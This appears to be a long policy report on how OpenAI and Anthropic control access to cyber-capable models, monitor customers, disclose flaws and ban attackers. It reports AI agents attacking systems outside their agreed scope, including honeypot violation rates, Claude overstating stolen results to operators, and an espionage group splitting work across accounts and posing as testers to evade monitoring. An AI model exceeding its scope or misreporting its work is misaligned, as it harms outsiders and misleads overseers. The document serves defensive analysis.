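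OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover client work, and customers who have it may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. Security vendors and consultancies can instead apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, as *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* explains. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that OpenAI allows to put its models into security products and managed services.

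Anthropic's approach looks better for the twelve-person testing firm because the firm knows what to submit and can build on the approval it already has. OpenAI's named partners are all large companies. OpenAI might still accept a small firm, but the firm can't learn much about its chances from those partners.

Anthropic counts independent bug-bounty work as "internal", even though the systems belong to someone else, because the researcher isn't working for a client. The restriction is about whom the work is for. Both companies also require permission from the target's owner.

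Neither company's rules put the provider in touch with that owner. Anthropic approves a firm's managed service, and the firm then chooses its clients. If a fraudster posing as a hospital's IT director hires the firm to break into the hospital, the firm is the only party likely to notice the fraud. Because the provider relies on the firm's judgement, it should also review the firm's procedure for checking permission.

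### Monitoring without reading everything

A ban on resale is hard to enforce if the provider can't see how customers use the model. But a penetration tester's conversations may contain working passwords, a map of the network and a list of unfixed flaws. A provider that stores such conversations from hundreds of security teams becomes an attractive target for attackers. Hospitals and banks may also have promised their patients and clients confidentiality. Many organisations therefore prefer zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers.

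In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. But some product features may still store data when zero retention is on, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Automated checks can also still examine each interaction as it happens.

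A system that keeps no record of past questions can't detect an attack made up of requests that each look ordinary, such as the same question asked about forty companies' servers in one afternoon.

Anthropic at first put monitoring ahead of confidentiality. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the company required businesses to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's verification programme still requires retention by default, along with human review of automated safety flags. Customers with an exemption can use zero retention, but only for internal work.

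OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a way to notice patterns across requests without letting the provider's staff read everything.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for signs of misuse across related interactions. It sends OpenAI what Axios calls a "narrowly defined safety signal", so OpenAI learns that a customer's activity looks suspicious without reading the conversations, and the customer keeps the protections of zero data retention. OpenAI requires the system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber, its most permissive model, with zero data retention, so those customers don't get complete privacy.

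A signal like this may justify a call to the customer or a temporary restriction. It is weaker grounds for a ban, because an authorised test and a crime can produce the same pattern. Reading the conversation wouldn't prove that the customer had permission, but it might show which server they were attacking and whom to ask about it.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. The customer keeps the activity records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's automated systems can still check the records for misuse, and the customer decides how long to keep them, as The Stack reported. When the systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it. The arrangement is not yet generally available,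 according to Anthropic's programme guide.

Alerting the customer works well when its key has been stolen, because it can recognise requests that its own staff didn't send. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert goes to the people breaking the rules. Even an honest customer needs someone to read the alerts, and a small hospital may not have anyone doing that at the weekend.

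OpenAI's design is better at catching dishonest customers but worse at giving honest ones the details they need. A provider could combine the two by sending the full alert to the customer and a bare signal to itself, then following up if the customer doesn't respond. For customers approved to write exploits, that seems a reasonable condition for looser safeguards. Anthropic requires ordinary data retention for products built on its verified access, so it appears to recognise the danger of leaving everything to the customer in at least that case.

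### When the model leaves the agreed scope

An honest customer can still lose control of an agent. If the agent gets stuck on the server it is supposed to test, it may find an easier way in through a neighbouring machine it has no permission to touch. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face in July without being told to. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set" (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

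OpenAI built a test of this, ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult task on one target surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Riley reported that, without added safety instructions, the older GPT-5.6-Cyber violated its scope in 5.51% of graded runs and the newer GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. At that rate, the newer model would commit about 70 violations in 100,000 runs.

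That is a large improvement, but 0.07% can still matter to a company that uses agents heavily. Over 1,000 such runs, GPT-6 Cyber would have about a 50% chance of attacking something off limits at least once. GPT-5.6-Cyber would reach the same chance in about 13 runs. The real risk could be lower, because few networks contain bait as obvious as OpenAI's, or higher, because some contain systems where a single mistake could hurt someone.

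OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when the safety instructions were added. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, since a model with a true violation rate of 0.07% would complete 1,000 runs without a violation about half the time. Customers should still use the instructions, because adding them takes almost no effort. They should also block the agent's network access to everything outside the agreed scope, so that a violation doesn't affect anyone else's computer.

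Training a model to stay within its scope protects outsiders from an honest customer's agent. It protects them much less from a dishonest customer, who can write the victim into the scope. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted a pre-release Claude model kept a scope file for each target, much as a professional tester would. An agent that followed those files would have attacked the systems the criminal had chosen.

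## Giving defenders the strongest models first and reporting the flaws found

Before these controls on customers matter, a provider has to choose whether and how to release a model. It can keep the model in-house, give it to selected organisations, release it with its cyber abilities restricted, or release it in full. The provider will usually have tested the model on real software, so it may already know of hundreds of flaws that others have to fix.

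### Four ways to release a model

Keeping a strong model in-house gives the provider time to build safeguards, but defenders can't use the model in the meantime, and rivals keep working on their own. A delay is easiest to justify when the provider has specific work to finish. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in summer 2026 while it strengthened protections against misuse. By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

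Starting with selected organisations makes sense because a few of them can protect many others. If a browser maker fixes a flaw, millions of people get the fix without having heard of the model. The provider can also watch fifty customers much more closely than fifty million. But it has to choose those customers, and the obvious choices often have good security already.

In a restricted release, only verified customers get the model's dangerous abilities, and the public gets the rest. Fable 5 and Astra both reached the public this way. The approach depends on safeguards that block some honest users and fail to stop some attackers.

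A full release gives access to one-person security teams that would never get through an application process. It is the right choice when the model adds little to what attackers already have, which was roughly OpenAI's view of its own models in early 2025. However, releasing an open-weight model cannot be undone.

Money also affects the choice. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to reassure investors and governments at once. A provider loses revenue by holding a model back, but calling the model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. The provider's test results therefore deserve more weight than its warnings.

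### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's wider programme

Anthropic had fairly strong evidence to justify holding back Claude Mythos Preview. Its previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders, on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The total was therefore about 50, as the usual figure of 40 leaves out the launch partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

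The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, since a hospital gains more from a secure supplier than from access to a model it has no staff to run.

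By then OpenAI had opened its programme to thousands of individuals, but it offered most permissive access to only a few companies, as Anthropic had from the start. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber went to only about 30 partners in June, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial, while many other people were offered a moderately loosened model. In October Anthropic added lower tiers and promised that they would include its later models, which made the two programmes similar. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, as Riley reported.

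### What GPT-6 Cyber found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, on 5 November 2026. At first only some Daybreak Red customers could use it, and the rest of that tier was due to get access within weeks. OpenAI rates both models Critical.

The company's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. For the Linux kernel, OpenAI built an automated pipeline in which some agents looked for suspicious code and others analysed it. Later stages confirmed each flaw, tried to exploit it and wrote a patch. The system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw exploited.

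These exploits give full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. They would help an intruder already inside the hospital's network, but they wouldn't let anyone in from outside. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people had already been discussing about a third of the flaws in public.

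Irregular's testers found a smaller lead over Astra than OpenAI did. They judged the two models broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. Even so, OpenAI's researchers exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as they had in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. A more elaborate pipeline may account for some of the increase, but a software maker that fixed the flaws in its code in July could evidently have many more to fix by November.

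### What the US government asked for

Anthropic described its early contacts with US officials about Mythos Preview as discussions, but in June the government gave it an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

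OpenAI faced a milder restriction before the general release of GPT-5.6, when it accepted a government access process that kept the model from most users for a few weeks. It called this a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. Under a cyber executive order, the company was also working with the administration on a framework meant to give later releases a repeatable process.

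Anthropic likewise accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets a transparent and fair procedure for doing so. Its complaint about June is persuasive. The government may have had good reasons, but a company can't fix a problem that nobody has described to it, and foreign hospitals lost access to a tool overnight over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed only minor flaws.

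By December the government was relying on cooperation again. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying that the frontier companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly. The quoted statement doesn't specify what a company must do when it has a new model to release.

### How long the head start lasts

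Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* promises defenders "a head start with our newest frontier model". The head start is useful only if defenders can find most of the important flaws, fix them and install the patches before attackers get an equally good model without effective safeguards.

Attackers would most likely get a comparable model as an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate was for general ability, and security skills may spread more slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. That would give the Glasswing partners a head start of 8 to 14 months, counting from April. Anthropic had an interest in making its programme look worthwhile, but its forecast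 is at least specific enough to check.

Patching also takes time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, found that software makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws it reported. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days to patch half of their most urgent flaws once a fix existed. If finding and checking a flaw takes another month, about four and a half months pass before half the users are safe.

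| If attackers catch up after | When half the users have the patch |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 1½ months too late |
| 8 months | About 3½ months to spare |
| 14 months | About 9½ months to spare |

Early access probably does give well-staffed software makers a head start, and some now work faster than older averages suggest. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The outlook is worse for volunteers, who may take much longer than 52 days to fix a flaw, and for the half of users who still haven't installed the patch.

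Those slow users may even end up worse off. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, and models make that quicker. If a programme produces five times as many patches, the hospital's small IT team has five times as many to install and less time for each. This is a reason to use part of a head start to work on automatic updates, but the flaws should still be fixed.

The Linux results suggest that a single head start also wears off, so defenders need early access to each stronger model. If they get it and keep up with repairs, an open-weight model released months later should mostly find flaws they have already fixed.

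More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also put the remaining time at months in an open letter in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell security products. The Five Eyes intelligence agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have less commercial interest in the warning, and they also wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

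### Whether attackers will just switch models

If attackers can do the same work with another model, holding this one back only slows defenders down. This objection is a good one for easy targets. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave two systems, built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*, the systems wrote more than 40 working exploits between them, and GPT-5.2 completed every task. Both models are older than Mythos Preview. An intruder who wants to exploit a published flaw in an unpatched file-transfer server doesn't need the newest model.

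The objection is much weaker for hardened targets. Opus 4.6 almost always failed in the Firefox experiment, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, so an attacker limited to the older model would have had almost none of those successes. An attacker who switches models also needs one that will help. OpenAI's Astra may be as capable as Mythos, but the attacker would still face OpenAI's safeguards.

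Restricting a strong model mainly protects software that attackers couldn't already break with older tools, such as browsers and operating systems. This is still a large benefit, because nearly everyone uses that software. Once freely available models can do a task equally well, a provider should drop the restriction for that task, because it then mostly inconveniences defenders.

Defenders can also find flaws without the newest model. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security company AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker might also have found it independently, which is the usual argument for reporting flaws quickly.

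### From a finding to a fix

Suppose Anthropic's model reads the code of the file-transfer program and flags a mistake in how it handles passwords. Someone still has to reproduce the problem, check that nobody has already reported it, and judge how much damage it could do. By November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the rest, since the firms may have started with the most promising ones. A confirmed flaw may also be trivial or a duplicate.

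Anthropic then reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after it. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, these are often volunteers. A good report explains how to reproduce the problem and suggests a patch. Anthropic also publishes a hash of its report, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The report can't be reconstructed from the hash, but once the report is published, anyone can check that the two match. This lets Anthropic prove what it knew and when, without helping an attacker in the meantime.

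The next step is to set a deadline for publishing the flaw. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, while Project Zero gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then usually waits another 30 so that users can install the patch. Deadlines exist because some companies used to ignore reports for years. They work well when a researcher reports one flaw to a large company, but a provider that reports fifty to two volunteer maintainers with the same deadline may publish flaws that nobody had time to fix. It would do better to agree with the maintainers on an order for fixing the flaws, starting with the worst, and to keep strict deadlines for makers that have the staff but don't act.

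The maintainers write, test and release a patch, ideally with a public notice and a CVE number so that users know to install it quickly. Some skip the notice. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes Anthropic's May count of the flaws it had reported. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, but only 88 of those had a public record. Anthropic waits until a project has fixed a flaw before naming the project in its ledger, and can then publish the details.

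### The repair backlog

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported haven't been marked fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked fixed in the November ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The company had made a similar count in September. The table combines the fixed and unfixed reports for those two months.

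| 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Marked fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| September | 2,298 | 202 | 8.8% |
| November | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |

Reports more than doubled between September and November, while the number of fixes in the ledger rose by only 15. The November total would be higher, but Anthropic had found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard*.

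VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This makes the programme look worse than it is, because Anthropic hasn't reported most of the findings and nobody can fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The ledger also covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and patched quietly. So 217 is a minimum, and Glasswing as a whole has probably led to many more fixes. The backlog for open-source projects still looks serious, because thousands of reports would remain open even after generous allowances for missing records.

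Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws with CVE numbers that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That could mean maintainers fixed the others in time, or that most of them weren't worth an attacker's effort.

Human checking was the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that its staff and contractors checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months. Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026) explains that the new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects that ask for it and sends reports with proposed fixes straight to their maintainers. Maintainers get reports sooner but have to weed out the mistakes themselves. VulnCheck found that the curl project, whose data-transfer program runs on billions of devices,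 had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs worth fixing, but a volunteer who has to read all 34 reports to find the 15 security flaws is doing checking that Anthropic used to pay for.

Maintainers' experiences vary widely. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library, fixed a cluster of flaws almost immediately, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, told a conference that AI-written kernel patches had gone from obvious rubbish to about two-thirds correct, according to AI Beat's *The Bug Is Probably in This File*. That is a great improvement, but people still have to review the patches to find the incorrect ones.

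### Who should pay for the repairs

It seems fair to expect a provider to pay at least for the work that its flaw reports create for maintainers. It sells models that make those flaws easier for attackers to find, it chooses how many reports to send, and it gets publicity from announcing large numbers of flaws. However, the provider didn't write the faulty code, and reporting a flaw does the maintainers a favour. Companies that build profitable products on free software arguably owe its maintainers more than the provider does.

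Paying engineers to fix the reported flaws wouldn't be expensive. If each of the 4,866 open reports took an engineer one day at $1,000, clearing the backlog would take 22 years of one person's work and cost about $4.9 million. The real cost could easily be several times higher, because some fixes take weeks. Even then it would be well below the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing, though even the $4.9 million estimate exceeds the $4 million in donations. Credits are useful for finding flaws and drafting patches, but they can't replace the wages volunteers would lose by taking a day off from their jobs.

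AI-written patches won't remove the need for people yet. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches succeeded. Some closed one route but left another open, and others passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, a patch that only looks right can be worse than none, because the maintainer closes the report and stops working on the flaw.

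OpenAI has designed its help around this problem. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "discovery alone does not protect users" and announced that it would pair its models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits, who check findings before maintainers see them. Each selected project gets a week of an engineer's time, including patches. At python.org, the engineers also repaired the process for publishing new releases, which should prevent some future flaws. For the Linux study, people reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them on with proposed fixes. This is better than sending raw reports, but one week per project is slow when thousands of projects need help.

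If a provider won't pay for repairs, it should at least send fewer reports and start with the dangerous flaws. But it shouldn't withhold the rest indefinitely. A private list of tens of thousands of possible flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and others could still find and exploit the unrepaired flaws on their own.

### A weakness that nobody can patch

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

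Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't work well here because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, which no maintainer can patch. Everyone who relies on the affected algorithms has to replace them, in products from browsers to bank cards, and that normally takes years. Replacements already exist in NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies have moved their target for finishing the switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. If two of the world's best-funded technology companies need months, a hospital with old equipment will need much longer, so a 90-day deadline for publishing the method would be reckless.

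Anthropic had been more open when nothing in use was at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing these attacks helped cryptographers choose better standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work, since the world is changing its algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is reasonable to publish attacks on proposals and withhold attacks on systems that people depend on.

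Secrecy makes the claim hard to check. Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack by running the code, while subtler results need formal proofs and experts to confirm that the right theorem was proved. In this case, outsiders have neither the code nor a proof. The US government took the findings seriously enough to issue public warnings, which is some evidence that they are real. The companies could have published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that people could later check what they had found.

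Withholding so much also caused confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is mainly to secrets that must last for decades, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and try to read them later. But outsiders couldn't tell whether this was the explanation. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that people "don't need to hoard food".

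Telling the US government first was defensible, because NIST sets standards that much of the world follows and the government can warn many organisations at once. But it is also the government most likely to want to use the weaknesses, since the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and governments sometimes keep flaws secret so they can use them to spy. Foreign hospitals and banks use the same cryptography and had no say in the timing. The companies did at least announce that the weaknesses exist, which limits how long any government can exploit them unnoticed.

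They should now set a date for naming the affected algorithms, even if they keep the methods secret for longer. The general advice to switch is enough for a company that can replace everything at once, but a hospital that can afford to replace only a few systems next year needs to know which ones are at risk.

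## Finding attackers among customers and cutting them off

Some customers will use a provider's models to attack people, however carefully the provider vets customers and releases its models. The first evidence of this is usually weak. The provider then has to find out which accounts are involved and whether their users have permission for what they are doing, and decide how quickly to stop them.

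According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share what they learned. Their best-documented investigation concerns an espionage campaign that began in September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

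### The first signal

Anthropic gets leads on attackers from automated systems, its own enforcement staff, partner organisations and public information. Classifiers check individual requests and answers. Investigators also use tools that look for patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic explained in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). One method is to summarise each conversation and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal an attack whose separate steps look harmless.

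In the GTG-1002 case, an automated system flagged the activity and a person then investigated. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress that this happened within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Other attackers have kept their access for much less time or much longer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean hackers who opened four accounts on one day in October 2024. Automated checks banned two of the accounts before the hackers had typed a prompt, because they were using internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to North Korea. A Chinese group, however, used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.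 Anthropic found that group only because its investigators searched for threats that the routine checks had missed.

At the hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly. That rule would flag almost every honest penetration tester, leaving investigators little time for anyone else. GTG-1002 was exposed by its sustained activity, which no single request would have shown.

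### Linking accounts and judging intent

GTG-1002 divided its work among many accounts, each handling small parts of attacks on different targets, and hid where its traffic came from. An investigator who judged the accounts one at a time might have cleared most of them.

Investigators can link accounts by their payment details, devices, internet addresses, tools, instructions and targets. A shared internet address is weak evidence, because a whole university may share one. The evidence is much stronger when two accounts run the same unusual program against the same company on the same evening.

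The owner of a suspicious account may also be a victim. In August 2026 Anthropic began locking people out of accounts after malware had stolen their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). In such cases the provider should end the stolen sessions and help the owner return safely, since a permanent ban would punish the wrong person. The account's history can help identify a takeover. If an account is used for a year to build a shop's website and then suddenly to sort stolen passwords in another language, a thief has probably taken it over.

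Once investigators know which accounts belong together, they can compare what the users claim with what they do. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive tests. But they had Claude search stolen databases and sort the contents by intelligence value, which a tester's client would not ask for.

The provider can ban attackers without knowing who they are, but their identity matters more when it decides whom to warn. Graham said Anthropic had high confidence in its attribution because of the group's hidden network, choice of targets and working hours. The operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Working hours alone are weak evidence, since many innocent people keep the same hours and an attacker can fake them, but they add some support when the other evidence is consistent with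 the same attribution.

### Banning at once or watching first

An immediate ban makes sense because attacks using AI can be very fast. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a provider monitors such an account for a day before banning it, the attack may be over by then. The provider would also be helping somebody it believes to be a criminal, which is hard to justify to the victim.

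Watching accounts before banning them makes sense because attackers learn from a ban that someone has noticed them. After Anthropic banned two of the four North Korean accounts, the hackers abandoned the other two. That was a good result because none of the accounts had done anything yet. If the hackers had been in the middle of several break-ins, the same ban might have driven them away before Anthropic knew who the victims were. By watching for a few hours, a provider can find more accounts and more organisations that need a warning.

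With GTG-1002, Anthropic took a middle course. It investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first attack. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought two weeks was a fast detection time for such a difficult case but noted that the attackers had continuous access throughout. It also wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic reported far fewer, "multiple operations per second," but even at that rate attackers could do a lot in two weeks.

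A provider should immediately cut off an account that is breaking into somebody's system. It can justify watching an account if the user is still preparing an attack, or if it can block the dangerous answers while leaving the account open. Even then, it should limit the watching to hours rather than days, and someone outside the investigation should have to approve any extension, because investigators will always have more to learn and will want to keep watching.

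### Saving evidence and improving safeguards

Before closing an account, investigators should save its requests, answers, tool results, login records and payment details. They should keep an unaltered copy and record who has handled it, so that a court can trust it later. Few people should have access, because the files may contain victims' passwords or medical records. The US Stored Communications Act lets the government require certain online services to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks a court order, but this can't recover records the service has already deleted. If the customer had zero data retention, there may be very little to save.

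The records can also mislead investigators. Claude often overstated its results to GTG-1002's operators, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. An investigator who trusts an agent's summary may therefore warn a company about a theft that never happened. Anthropic's team used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the case, so the team had the same reason as the attackers to check Claude's results.

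The provider can then use the case to improve its safeguards. After the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic improved its security classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. A provider should test such changes on the work of real penetration testers before using them. The group posed as testers and relied mostly on the same open-source tools as real testers, so a classifier trained carelessly on its activity could learn to block those testers too.

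### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, or about 17 observations per account.

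Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The score counts impact, which may explain some of the difference, because an intruder already inside a network can do more damage than one still writing code.

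The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Technical skill had little to do with how risky an account was. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk attackers used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude carry out long sequences of steps on its own. Investigators therefore shouldn't dismiss a customer or become alarmed just because of how skilled the questions seem.

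The study leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and probably many who asked only a few careful questions and left too little to classify. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the real link between skill and risk could be stronger than it appears. The link could also look weaker than it is because the sample contains only people whose behaviour was bad enough for a ban.

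Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 attackers are active in each half of the year, and 500 of them are medium or high risk. In the first half, the provider catches 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the others, so 33% of those it catches are medium or high risk. In the second half, it again catches 200 low-risk attackers but 255 of the others, so the share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

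Better detection could explain the whole rise only if detection of the more dangerous attackers had become about two and a half times better. That would be a big improvement for a single year, so at least part of the rise is probably real. The researchers also found attackers using Claude less to develop tools and more to look for user accounts on networks they had apparently already entered. But the score draws partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could affect both who gets caught and how risky they look. The researchers also claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of dangerous accounts doesn't show that.

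### Adding up a risk score

The study's risk score adds three parts: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Security experts more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Multiplying works badly when an investigator doesn't yet know one of the values.

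Suppose an unknown customer uses an agent to build a program that spreads by itself between unpatched file-transfer servers. The customer hasn't mentioned a purpose, and there is no sign of a victim. Another customer is a known fraudster who wants help wording an online advertisement. For simplicity, we score each part from 0 to 10.

| Customer | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
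|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, with a self-spreading program | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Known fraudster, with an advertisement | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

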